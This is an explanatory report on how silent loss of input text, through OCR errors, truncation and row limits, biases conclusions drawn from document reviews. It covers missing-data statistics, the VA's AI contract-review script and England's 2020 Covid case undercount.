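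Such gaps also reflect differences between the documents. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 5.0% on modern handwritten Chinese, but 83.5% on the Chinese pages that Boillet and colleagues took from a historical collection. They used only about ten pages for most languages, so a few difficult pages can change a language's score a lot. Some of the worst rates also come from text that models added, such as the small model LightOnOCR-2's 1,666% on Vietnamese.

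### Historical documents and the Black press

*A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) reviewed OCR research published between 2006 and 2025, with a focus on Black newspapers in the United States. These newspapers rarely appeared in the training data that developers reported or in the benchmarks they used. Several of the 13 systems in the survey were trained mainly on documents that tobacco companies released in litigation, mostly American business papers from the 20th century. Only three systems had published numerical results for historical scans. One of them, olmOCR 2, scored 82.3% on old mathematics texts but 47.7% on historical scans in general.

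Beyene and Dancy then ran three systems on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, an African American newspaper published in New York in 1837. Tesseract read straight across the columns and merged poetry with civic reports. Surya, a newer system that analyses page layout, repeated strings of characters. olmOCR 2 replaced names with more common words and invented text. The researchers had no correct transcript to compare against, and one page cannot show how often such failures occur. But it does show that a newer system can fail less visibly than an older one, since a reader would notice Surya's repeated characters but not a plausible wrong name.

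Training on similar material can reduce these losses. The survey cites OCR4all, which made 84% fewer errors on 19th-century Gothic type after its developers trained it on transcripts of texts printed in that type. This suggests that the gap comes partly from what developers choose to train and test on, and that an archive with enough correct transcripts could narrow it.

The reference transcripts can be incomplete too. *CHURRO* examined 50 examples and found two whose reference transcripts left out part of the page. If a passage is missing from the reference, a benchmark cannot detect when a system omits it, and may penalise a system that transcribes it correctly.

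### When models cope with damaged text

Models can also work around damage other than watermarks. In InduOCRBench, OCR accuracy was just under 80% on complex backgrounds and very high-resolution pages, but the pipeline still answered 85–89% of the questions correctly. This depends on the layout being preserved. On historical books with unusual reading orders, the pipeline answered only half the questions correctly.

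Part of this apparent recovery may occur because an OCR score covers the whole document, while a question usually depends on a small part of it. The model can therefore answer correctly when the damage is elsewhere. But a conclusion that the document contains no problems depends on every page, so damage anywhere could make it wrong.

Skipping OCR and giving models the page images is not a reliable remedy. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 answer from images of the retrieved pages, accuracy on text with meaningful formatting rose from 40.32% to 51.58%, because the model could see the formatting. But average accuracy across all document types fell from 73.54% to 52.92%.

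In *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025), Most, Winjum and colleagues expected image-based search to cope better with poor scans than OCR-based search. They graded 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy by visible damage, from digital originals to almost illegible scans. The OCR-based system instead handled unfamiliar documents better, but it also used a much larger model to read the pages, with 90 billion parameters against 7 billion for the image-based system. The study shows that a strong OCR model can keep damaged documents usable, but it does not settle which approach is better when the models are the same size.

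### Where adverse findings sit

These studies show that loss varies with the type of document. A reviewer also needs to know whether it varies with what they are looking for, such as a failed test or a breach of contract. The benchmarks imply that it does only if such findings are more common in the types of document that systems read badly. If failed tests are equally common in typed and handwritten reports, losing half the handwritten ones leaves the failure rate about the same.

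There is little evidence about where in a document findings appear. None of these benchmarks records which pages contain a fault, a breach or other bad news. Sun and colleagues list lost "annotations and marginal evidence" as one effect of misread handwriting, but they describe this as a risk and did not count how often it happened.

Clustering is plausible because an engineer may type the routine parts of a report and add a problem by hand in the margin, or record test results in a table that runs over several pages. But organisations also repeat important findings. If valve 7's failure appears in a handwritten note, a typed summary and a repair order, losing the note may do no harm. The bias could also run the other way. If a company wrote a separate typed report for every failure but recorded successful tests only in a handwritten log, extraction would lose mostly successes and the failure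 rate would look too high.

Loss can also depend on the finding itself, whatever the document type. Vision-language models tend to replace unlikely text with likely text. In the DAISY test, for example, one changed "denturist" to "dentist". A finding is often an unlikely detail, such as one abnormal pressure in a column of normal ones. If a model changes that reading to a typical value, the failure disappears from the data because it was unusual. Statisticians would call such data missing not at random (MNAR). Data are missing at random (MAR) if the loss depends only on a recorded feature, such as whether a page is handwritten. The handwriting studies make MNAR loss plausible, but they did not test for it on abnormal readings in inspection records.

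An organisation could investigate its own archive by noting whether each confirmed finding in past audits came from typed text, a table, a scan or a handwritten note, then comparing the proportions with those in the archive as a whole. This works only if the auditors used the original documents, because findings drawn from extracted text would already leave out whatever the extraction had lost.

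## When does missing content bias a conclusion, and by how much?

The bias in a rate can depend more on how closely the loss is related to the findings than on how much is lost. Dropping half an archive can leave the measured failure rate unchanged, while dropping one record in twelve can make it a third too low. Statisticians were studying this problem long before language models existed, mostly in surveys where people skip questions.

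### Rubin's three categories

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now use three categories that grew out of his answer. In the formal version, y is the complete dataset, m is a pattern showing which entries survived, and P(m | y) is the probability of that pattern given the data. The definitions below follow Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*

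- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(m | y) = P(m | y*) for every pattern m and every two possible datasets y and y*. The loss has nothing to do with the data.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if the same equality holds whenever y and y* agree on all the entries that survive under m. The chance of loss can depend on values the analyst still has, but not on the lost values themselves.
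- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the equality fails for some such pair. Even after the analyst takes the surviving values into account, the chance of loss depends on what was lost.

Van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to illustrate the three types of missing data. Missing weights are MCAR if the batteries run out, MAR if the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone noted the surface each time, and MNAR if the scale fails more often under heavy objects.

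Despite the name, losses that are "missing at random" (MAR) can be very selective. Rubin showed that under MAR, an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can leave the loss process out of the model, as long as the parameters behind the loss are separate from the ones under study. The analysis still has to use the recorded features that explain the loss, so simply averaging the surviving records is not enough.

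Definitions of MAR also differ in a way that matters for audits. Seaman and colleagues found that Rubin's original condition covers only the pattern of loss that occurred, whereas most later authors apply it to every pattern that could have occurred, as the definitions above do. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed about a dataset with no missing values, which Heitjan called MAR even though the chance of loss depended on the value. An auditor with a single archive may need only Rubin's narrower condition. An organisation approving a pipeline for future archives needs the broader one, because a run with no harmful losses may have been luck.

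### One thousand incident reports

Suppose a company holds 1,000 incident reports, and 100 of them, or 10%, describe serious incidents. Extraction returns no text for 40 of the serious reports and 45 of the ordinary ones. A model correctly classifies the remaining 915 and finds 60 serious incidents, a rate of 60/915, or 6.6%. If the software counts blank reports as harmless, the rate falls to 60/1,000, or 6.0%.

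Chance alone would almost never produce this result. If the 85 losses were MCAR, on average eight or nine would be serious, and the observed rate would fall between about 9.4% and 10.6% in 95% of cases.

Whether the reviewer can correct the estimate depends on why the serious reports went missing. Suppose 170 of the reports are handwritten, including 80 of the serious ones. The parser reads every typed report but fails on half of the handwritten ones, whatever they contain. It therefore loses 40 serious and 45 ordinary reports, as before. These losses are MAR because, within each format, serious and ordinary reports are equally likely to be lost.

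The reviewer can correct for the missing reports by reweighting, which means calculating the rate of serious reports separately for each format and weighting it by the number of reports the company holds in that format. Of the 85 readable handwritten reports, 40 are serious, so the reviewer infers that 80 of all 170 handwritten reports are serious. Adding the 20 serious typed reports gives 100 in 1,000, the true rate.

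But the parser might lose 60 serious and 25 ordinary handwritten reports, perhaps because people write more hurriedly after a serious incident. It still loses 85 reports, all handwritten, but the losses are now MNAR. Only 20 of the 85 readable handwritten reports are serious, so the reviewer infers that 40 of the 170 handwritten reports are serious, adds the 20 serious typed reports, and estimates an overall rate of 6.0%.

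| | Full archive | Readable under MAR loss | Readable under MNAR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, serious | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 90 | 45 | 65 |
| Typed, serious | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Typed, ordinary | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Rate among readable reports | 10% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Rate after reweighting by format | 10% | 10% | 6.0% |

Reweighting improved the MNAR estimate from 4.4% to 6.0%, but the reviewer could not tell from the data that it is still too low. A different archive, with 40 serious and 130 ordinary handwritten reports, would leave the same readable reports if the parser lost half of each kind, and for that archive 6.0% would be correct.

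The category also depends on what the company has recorded. Suppose serious reports go missing because they are longer. If the company logged each file's page count before extraction, the reviewer can group the reports by format and length, and the losses may then be MAR. Script and layout are also worth logging because extraction quality varies with them.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in an average taken from incomplete data. To apply it to the incident reports, let R be 1 for a readable report and 0 for an unreadable one, and let X be 1 for a serious report and 0 for an ordinary one. The average of R is the readable share, f. The observed rate is the average of R × X divided by f, and the true rate is the average of X. Subtracting one from the other gives:

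error = (average of R × X − f × average of X) / f

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and X, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of X and dividing by f leaves:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In the incident archive, 6% of all reports are both readable and serious. If readability and seriousness were unrelated, the figure would be 0.915 × 10%, or 9.15%. The covariance is therefore −0.0315, and dividing it by 0.915 gives an error of −3.4 percentage points. The square-root term is 0.305 and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the correlation between being readable and being serious is −0.38.

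The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever caused the loss, as long as the values in the readable records are correct. The error depends on how closely loss is related to the finding, what share of the archive is readable, and how much the records vary, but not on the number of records.

Meng uses the formula to calculate an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would typically be as far from the truth:

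effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the incident archive, this gives about 76, or 71 after correcting for drawing from only 1,000 reports. The 915 readable reports therefore estimate the rate about as well as 76 reports drawn at random and read in full.

The usual margin of error does not account for this bias. For 60 serious reports out of 915, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 8.2%, which excludes the true rate. If the archive were ten times larger and lost reports in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 6.1%–7.1%, but the effective sample size would still be about 76. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

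### The 2016 election and small correlations

Meng applied the formula to a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election. Because the results were known, he could calculate the correlation between responding and supporting a candidate from the survey's error in each state. The correlation averaged about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, meaning they were very slightly less likely to report their preference.

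At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, although the conventional formula would give 0.06 points. For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlations centred on zero. The same incomplete data can therefore be badly biased for one question and almost unbiased for another.

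Such a small correlation produced such a large error because the polls reached so few voters. When f is 1%, √((1 − f)/f) is about 10. In the incident archive it is 0.305, and a correlation of −0.005 would shift the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. A weak correlation between loss and findings therefore matters much more when a pipeline truncates heavily than when it reads nearly everything. If an API parses only the first 1,000 of 4,000 inspections in a spreadsheet, the square-root term is 1.73, so a given correlation would produce an error almost six times as large as in the incident archive. Since the sheet is in date order, even a gradual rise in failures as the valves age would create such a correlation.

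Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, produced the same effect deliberately, using conversations in which people had rated a language model's responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. As they sampled more, the bias persisted, and the proportion of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

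A reviewer cannot estimate ρ from the readable reports alone, because R is 1 for all of them. With ρ, the reviewer could use the formula to calculate the error and therefore the true rate. Meng needed the election results to estimate ρ. An audit rarely has an equivalent, but bounds and follow-up samples of the lost records can partly compensate for its absence.

### When the observed rate is too high

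The error has the same sign as the correlation, so losing mostly ordinary records makes the rate too high. If the company typed all 100 serious reports and wrote all 900 ordinary ones by hand, and the parser lost half of the handwritten ones, the observed rate would be 100/550, or 18.2%, and the correlation would be +0.30.

When serious reports are rare, losing a small part of an archive can lower the observed rate of serious reports far more than it can raise it. If all 85 reports lost from the incident archive were ordinary, the observed rate would be 10.9%, less than one point too high. If all 85 were serious, the observed rate would be 1.6%.

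*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first Covid-19 vaccine dose. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14. In April, a random sample of 10 adults would, on average, have estimated national uptake more accurately than a week of responses to the Facebook survey. The third survey had only about 1,000 responses per wave but recruited participants more carefully, and its uncertainty intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

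Reweighting did not solve the problem there either. The Facebook survey's weights did not include education or race, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau's weights included both, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Respondents may have differed from nonrespondents even within the same demographic group, as serious handwritten reports differed from ordinary ones in the MNAR example.

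The designers of the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can measure whether a survey suits every purpose, and that for tasks such as deciding where to send resources, its effective sample size was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. They have a point in principle, because if a pipeline loses the same share of serious reports at every site and in every year, the company can still see which sites are getting worse. But the loss has to stay constant, and Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew between January and May, which distorted the trend as well.

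### When the review gives an all-clear

An all-clear needs a different calculation because the reviewer wants to know whether any hazard exists, not how common hazards are. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before the review, that a plant's files describe a hazard. Suppose also that the model detects the hazard 95% of the time when it receives the text describing it, and that it never raises a false alarm.

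A hazard exists in 20% of cases. With no input loss, 5% of these hazards go undetected, so 1% of all cases have a hazard and a clean report. The 80% of cases without a hazard always get a clean report. The chance of a hazard after a clean report is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.80), or 1.2%.

Now suppose that extraction has a 40% chance of losing the text that describes the hazard. The model's chance of detecting a hazard falls to 60% × 95% = 57%, so it misses a hazard in 20% × 43% = 8.6% of cases. After the same clean report, the chance of a hazard is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.80), or 9.7%, about eight times as high as it would be without the extraction loss.

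A better model would barely help. Even if it detected every hazard in the text it received, the chance of a hazard after a clean report would be 9.1%.

The 40% is the chance of losing the relevant text, which can differ greatly from the share of the archive that is missing. The incident archive lost 8.5% of its reports but 40% of the serious ones. A reviewer who assumed that a report of a hazard was no more likely to go missing than any other report would estimate the remaining risk at 3.2% instead of 9.7%.

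### When a hazard appears in several documents

Repeated mentions of a problem protect a review only if extraction doesn't lose them all together. The table shows the chance that a hazard exists when the report found none. It assumes that three documents would mention the hazard, that extraction has a 40% chance of losing each mention, and that the model detects the hazard 95% of the time if at least one mention reaches it.

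| How the three mentions go missing | Chance that all three are lost | Chance of a hazard after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Partly through a shared fault | 21.3% | 5.9% |
| Always together | 40% | 9.7% |

In the middle row, a single fault has a 20% chance of removing all three mentions. If it does not occur, each mention has an independent 25% chance of being lost, so the overall chance of losing any given mention is still 40%. Extra mentions help little, because the shared fault would remove them too. Even with ten mentions, the chance of a hazard after a clean report would be 5.7%.

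One fault in a document pipeline can remove several copies of the same information. If an engineer's note, the shift log and the repair record are all handwritten, a parser that cannot read handwriting will lose all three. They will also be lost if they sit in one long PDF, after the point where the software cuts it off. Copies offer more protection when they differ in format and arrive by different routes, such as a handwritten note and an entry in a maintenance database.

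A similar problem arises when an organisation asks several models to check the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, tests whether models from different companies make related errors, which would make three models "function as a single oracle". If three models all receive text from the same parser, the organisation cannot tell from their agreement what the parser dropped.

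### Missingness graphs

An analyst can still estimate some quantities after an MNAR loss. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2019) show how to work out which ones. They begin with a missingness graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable that can go missing has an extra node for whether it is missing.

Their first example is a school study of age, gender and obesity in which some students' weights are missing. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow points to the loss node and the data are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer, an arrow runs from age to the loss node, and the data are MAR because the school knows every student's age. If obese students are reluctant to give their weight, an arrow runs from obesity to its own loss node, and the data are MNAR. In the incident archive, an arrow from format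 to the loss node would make the data MAR, and an arrow from seriousness itself would make them MNAR.

Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some method would converge on its true value as the amount of data grew. If a quantity is not recoverable under the assumed graph, more data or a better algorithm won't help. One of their examples is a survey that asks only about income, which the very rich and the very poor tend not to answer. Without other information, the true distribution of incomes can't be recovered from the responses.

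The same kind of loss can leave other estimates unbiased. Suppose that in the incident archive, only seriousness affects whether a report is readable. The 60 readable serious reports are then a random sample of all 100 serious reports. A reviewer can use them to estimate what share of serious incidents happened at night, even though the observed rate of serious incidents is wrong.

Sometimes a separate record makes it possible to recover the rate as well. To adapt another of their examples, suppose a maintenance database shows which of the 1,000 incidents led to a repair order, including those with unreadable reports. The total is 260, or 26%. Among the readable reports, repair orders followed 48 of the 60 serious incidents (80%) and 171 of the 855 ordinary ones (20%). If seriousness alone determines which reports go missing, these percentages also hold for the whole archive. Writing s for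 the true share of serious incidents:

0.80 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.26

The solution is s = 0.10, the true rate. This method works only if repair orders are more common after one kind of incident than the other. If they followed 20% of both, s would cancel out of the equation.

Recovery is also possible when two fields affect each other's loss. Suppose a high repair cost makes the severity rating more likely to go missing, and a high severity rating makes the cost more likely to go missing. These data are MNAR, but Mohan and Pearl show that an analyst can still recover the full relationship between cost and severity if neither value affects its own loss and the loss of one field does not cause the loss of the other. The method gives more weight to complete records that were less likely to survive intact.

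Document pipelines will often break the condition that one loss does not cause another. A dropped page removes every field on it, and truncation removes everything after the cut. *Monotone Missing Data* (2024) describes one pattern linked to failed recovery, called a "colluder", in which the loss of one field depends on both the value of a second field and whether that second field is missing. An analyst therefore has to draw the graph for the actual pipeline before using a method from survey research.

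The same reasoning applies to reviews that look for causes. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) shows that a causal graph that can be identified from complete data can also be identified from incomplete data, provided the full distribution of the data is recoverable.

### Assumptions the data cannot test

The repair-order calculation relied on the assumption that seriousness alone determined which reports went missing. A second reviewer might assume instead that the loss depended only on whether a report had a repair order, perhaps because mechanics took those reports to the workshop and brought them back stained. The losses would then be MAR, since the database lists every repair order, and the reviewer could correct for them by reweighting. Among readable reports, 48 of the 219 with a repair order are serious, as are 12 of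 the 696 without one. Weighting these rates by the shares of all reports with and without a repair order, 26% and 74%, gives an estimate that 7.0% of all reports are serious.

Both reviewers have the same data, and both assumptions fit it perfectly, but one gives 10% and the other 7.0%. Collecting more reports through the same pipeline would not show which is right. Mohan and Pearl conclude that no general algorithm can decide from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable, or how to recover it. The analyst has to know something about what causes the loss, such as how the parser works or who wrote the reports.

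They also prove that some assumptions are untestable. The simplest is that a variable has no effect on its own loss. To test it, a reviewer would have to compare the seriousness of readable and unreadable reports, but the seriousness of the unreadable ones is missing.

A reviewer can still rule out MCAR if, for example, the parser loses half of the handwritten reports and none of the typed ones. A reviewer can also test for MAR, but only when at least two fields have missing values. Suppose the pipeline sometimes loses the severity rating and sometimes the cost estimate. Among handwritten reports with a readable severity rating, MAR implies that the cost estimate is missing equally often from serious and ordinary reports. If it is missing more often from the serious ones, the losses are not MAR. Passing the test does not prove MAR, because severity could still affect whether the rating itself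 is lost.

### When nobody knows what is missing

All the corrections so far require the reviewer to know which values are missing, but silent input loss leaves no indicator of this. Seaman and colleagues note that the surviving values cannot be interpreted without the pattern of loss. According to *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022), the standard ways of handling missing data, from discarding incomplete records to filling in the gaps, all require an indicator of whether each value is missing.

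Missing content can bias a conclusion in several ways that leave the reviewer's table looking complete. Software may count a blank report as harmless. A report may lose only the page that describes the injury, and the model then classifies the remaining text as ordinary. A database may return 1,000 of its 61,000 entries without giving the total, so the count leaves out the other 60,000.

Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data*, studied a similar problem in ordinary databases. An online form might set gender to "male" by default, or a customer who does not want to give a date of birth might choose 1 January, the first option in the menus. The database then contains a valid value where the real one is missing. Hua and Pei found such values in the US Food and Drug Administration's reports of adverse drug events and in a well-known diabetes dataset that many machine-learning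 researchers had treated as complete. Their detection method assumes the disguised entries are spread fairly randomly across the data, so it may fail when losses are concentrated in one kind of document.

If nothing marks which values are missing, a rate can be impossible to determine without further assumptions, even when the losses are MCAR. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (2024) shows this for data in which a zero can mean either a true zero or a missing value. For example, if 60 of 1,000 reports in an archive are classified as serious, the true rate could be 6% with no loss, 8% if a quarter of the serious findings were lost, or 10% if 40% were lost.

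The count of 60 is still useful as a minimum. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats under-reporting as a form of missing data in which each recorded count is a lower bound on the true one. The same is true of a document review if the model raises no false alarms, but the lower bound doesn't show how far above 60 the true number might be.

Silent loss also prevents corrections from working when they otherwise would. When the parser lost half of the handwritten reports regardless of their content, reweighting by format restored the true rate of 10%. If the software records the 85 blank reports as ordinary, the reviewer finds 40 serious reports among 170 handwritten ones and 20 among 830 typed ones. Reweighting these figures gives 6.0%, the same as the unweighted rate. A gap marker on each blank report would have let the reviewer recover the correct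 rate.

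## What happened when reviews ran on incomplete input?

The incident archive was invented, so its true rate was known. In a real review, someone has to recover the missing material before anyone can work out how its loss affected the conclusions. Two public cases come close to allowing this. In a 2025 review of US government contracts, a language model received only the opening pages. England's 2020 Covid case count involved no AI, but it left a day-by-day record of what went missing.

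### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025, President Donald Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined its review on 17 March through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. According to the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the code, Lavingia wrote the first version of a script to review the contracts the next day. The script used an OpenAI model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. The model flagged more than 2,000.

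The script put each contract through the model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and the second decided whether the contract was munchable. Both passes received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, so for longer contracts the second pass could not recover anything the first had missed past that limit.

Lavingia knew about the limit. He told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract, although OpenAI had models that accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. In late March he published a version of the script on GitHub, where anyone who read the code could find the cut. It is less clear whether the VA staff who received the results knew about it. Lavingia said he gave them a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below. Such a list doesn't show how much of each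 contract the model received.

### What the first 10,000 characters leave out

At 2,000 characters a page, 10,000 characters cover five pages. The model would receive all of a five-page contract, a quarter of a 20-page one and 5% of a 100-page one, so the model read the longest contracts least completely.

The cut also always removes the end of a long contract. Many federal contracts follow a standard order, with the form and prices first, then a description of the work, then the contract clauses and attachments. Any subject that usually comes up late will be missing from the reviewed text of nearly every long contract.

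One instruction in the script was to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion work, which the administration wanted to end. The model flagged very few on these grounds. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely to appear in the first few pages of a contract. The truncated input is a plausible explanation, but the VA may also have had few such contracts, and the instructions never defined what counted as one. Running the same script on the full texts would help separate these explanations, but ProPublica reports no such test.

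Missing text would have the opposite effect on the patient care criterion. The script was supposed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but if the evidence of that support first appeared on page 12, the model was more likely to flag the contract. The same cut can therefore cause a review to miss contracts when the reviewer is looking for a reason to cancel, and to wrongly flag them when the reviewer is looking for a reason to keep them.

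### The ceiling-lift contract

One contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients at several VA medical centres. The model labelled every field "not found" but still marked the contract as munchable, citing a lack of "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assuming the services were administrative. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" that needed proper maintenance and inspection.

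The parser may have caused this failure by returning little or no text, as it would for a scan without OCR. Truncation may not explain why the model failed to find the contract number, because that number normally appears on the first page, which the model should have received. ProPublica's account does not establish the cause.

The example shows how missing input became a reason to cancel a contract. The model had to choose between "munchable" and "not munchable", and it treated missing evidence of patient care as evidence that the contract involved none. Software could also have caught the "not found" in every field, and a simple rule could have sent any contract with no extracted details to a person without asking the model for a verdict.

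### Faults that the full text would not have fixed

The script had several other faults, and it would be a mistake to blame the cut for all of its errors.

| Fault | Example from ProPublica | Would the full text have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | The model flagged internet service for VA offices | Probably not, because it had identified the service correctly |
| Wrong contract values | The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 | Not reliably, because some files were outdated versions |
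| No background on the VA | The model flagged a core part of the VA's own purchasing system | Probably not, because the missing knowledge was about the department |
| One-sided corrections | Clarifications in the instructions dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts | No |

The internet contract differs from the ceiling lifts. The model described the service accurately, then reasoned that it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. This verdict came from the instruction, which more text about the internet connection would not have changed.

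The same applies to the more than 500 contracts that the model flagged because VA staff could supposedly do the work. That depended on the department's staffing, which a contract with an outside company would not normally describe. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

Some of the wrong values had a simpler fix than a longer input. Experts pointed out that public databases already held accurate contract values, so the script did not need to extract them from the documents.

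Experts attributed at least some of the errors to the older models used in the review. A newer model would have reasoned better and also accepted longer inputs. If someone reran the review with a newer model and the full text, nobody could tell whether the model or the full text had produced any improvement. A fair test of the cut would use the same model and instructions and change only the length of the text.

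### How the script became public

The VA did not disclose that AI had helped select contracts. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says the story began when a source approached the reporter Vernal Coleman. The source supplied internal documents, including a memo on automating contract selection, and later the code and some of its results.

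The reporters found the 10,000-character limit in the code, but they could find the ceiling-lift contract only by comparing the model's answers with the contracts. They also checked public contracting records and identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia agreed to speak on the record after DOGE dismissed him in May.

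### What the staff review could catch

Lavingia and the VA both say people made the final decisions. Lavingia said no contract ended "without human review", and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz told ProPublica that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the specialists responsible for the contracts.

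Staff review can keep a contract that the model wrongly flagged from being cancelled, if the reviewers know the contract or open the full document. It is less likely to find a contract that the model should have flagged but didn't, because that contract is further down the list.

Most of the evidence that the VA's reviews were rushed predates the script. An internal email limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, which left the people deciding with very little information of their own. In September 2026, the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of the cancellations. According to Bureaucracy Times' blog post on the findings, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), officials received 1,049 contract actions on 21 February 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back. Some offices did not finish,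 and one director told the inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

Lavingia had not yet joined DOGE, so these events don't show how carefully staff checked his list. But the orders continued, and the inspector general counted at least 47 between February and June telling officials to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts.

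Heckman (2026) reported in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the watchdog also found the VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts. This supports the department's account of its procedures, but an agency can meet those requirements without anyone reading the pages that the model never received.

### What nobody has shown about the cancellations

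No one has traced a cancellation to truncation alone. That would require showing that the script flagged a contract the VA later cancelled, that the decisive passage came after the first 10,000 characters, that the model changes its verdict when given the full text, and that staff relied on the original verdict. ProPublica found two dozen contracts that were flagged and later cancelled, but its reporting does not establish the other conditions.

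Many of the best-known cancellations cannot have come from the script. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) is dated 5 March, nearly two weeks before Lavingia started work, and attributes those cancellations to a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts.

In a letter of 13 June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to examine the use of AI and to identify every terminated contract that Lavingia had picked out (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025). *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions it reviewed, worth about $1.1 billion. Officials had reinstated the other 1,775 or had never terminated them. An action can be a single order under a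 larger contract, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2,000 contracts on the script's list. The total also does not show how many of the terminations began with the script.

The VA's records made such matching harder. The department had first reported terminations worth $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). In July 2025 it sent Congress a list of 1,667 contracts that it said were terminated or being terminated, but the inspector general could confirm only 366. Most of the others were orders for items such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps that had ended on schedule. Anyone who matched the script's list against the July list would have counted such orders as cancellations.

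### England's missing Covid cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England collected positive Covid test results from commercial laboratories. An automated process loaded them into Excel templates, which supplied the daily case figures and the contact-tracing system. The templates used XLS, an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet, compared with more than a million in the newer format. Each test result took up several rows, and when a template was full, the process left out the remaining results and continued without reporting an error.

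*Does Contact Tracing Work?*, by the economists Fetzer and Graeber, puts the loss at 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. The people affected still received their positive results and advice to isolate. But contact tracers did not know about them, and neither ministers nor the public knew that the daily figures were incomplete.

Public Health England later published how many cases were missing for each day. The table adds these cases to the daily totals first reported for the whole United Kingdom.

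| Date (2020) | First reported | Missing | Corrected total | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 6,874 | 957 | 7,831 | 12% |
| 26 September | 6,042 | 744 | 6,786 | 11% |
| 27 September | 5,693 | 757 | 6,450 | 12% |
| 28 September | 4,044 | 0 | 4,044 | 0% |
| 29 September | 7,143 | 1,415 | 8,558 | 17% |
| 30 September | 7,108 | 3,049 | 10,157 | 30% |
| 1 October | 6,914 | 4,133 | 11,047 | 37% |
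| 2 October | 6,968 | 4,786 | 11,754 | 41% |

About three-quarters of the missing cases belonged to the last three days. From one Friday to the next, the reported figure rose by 1%, from 6,874 to 6,968, while the corrected figure rose by 50%. In the last four days, the published numbers made the epidemic look as if it had levelled off at about 7,000 cases a day, when it was growing quickly.

The row limit explains this pattern. On a quiet day the templates had room for every result, and the process lost none on 28 September. On busier days it dropped the results that did not fit, so the losses grew with the epidemic and hid much of its growth. The data were therefore missing not at random (MNAR) for trend analysis.

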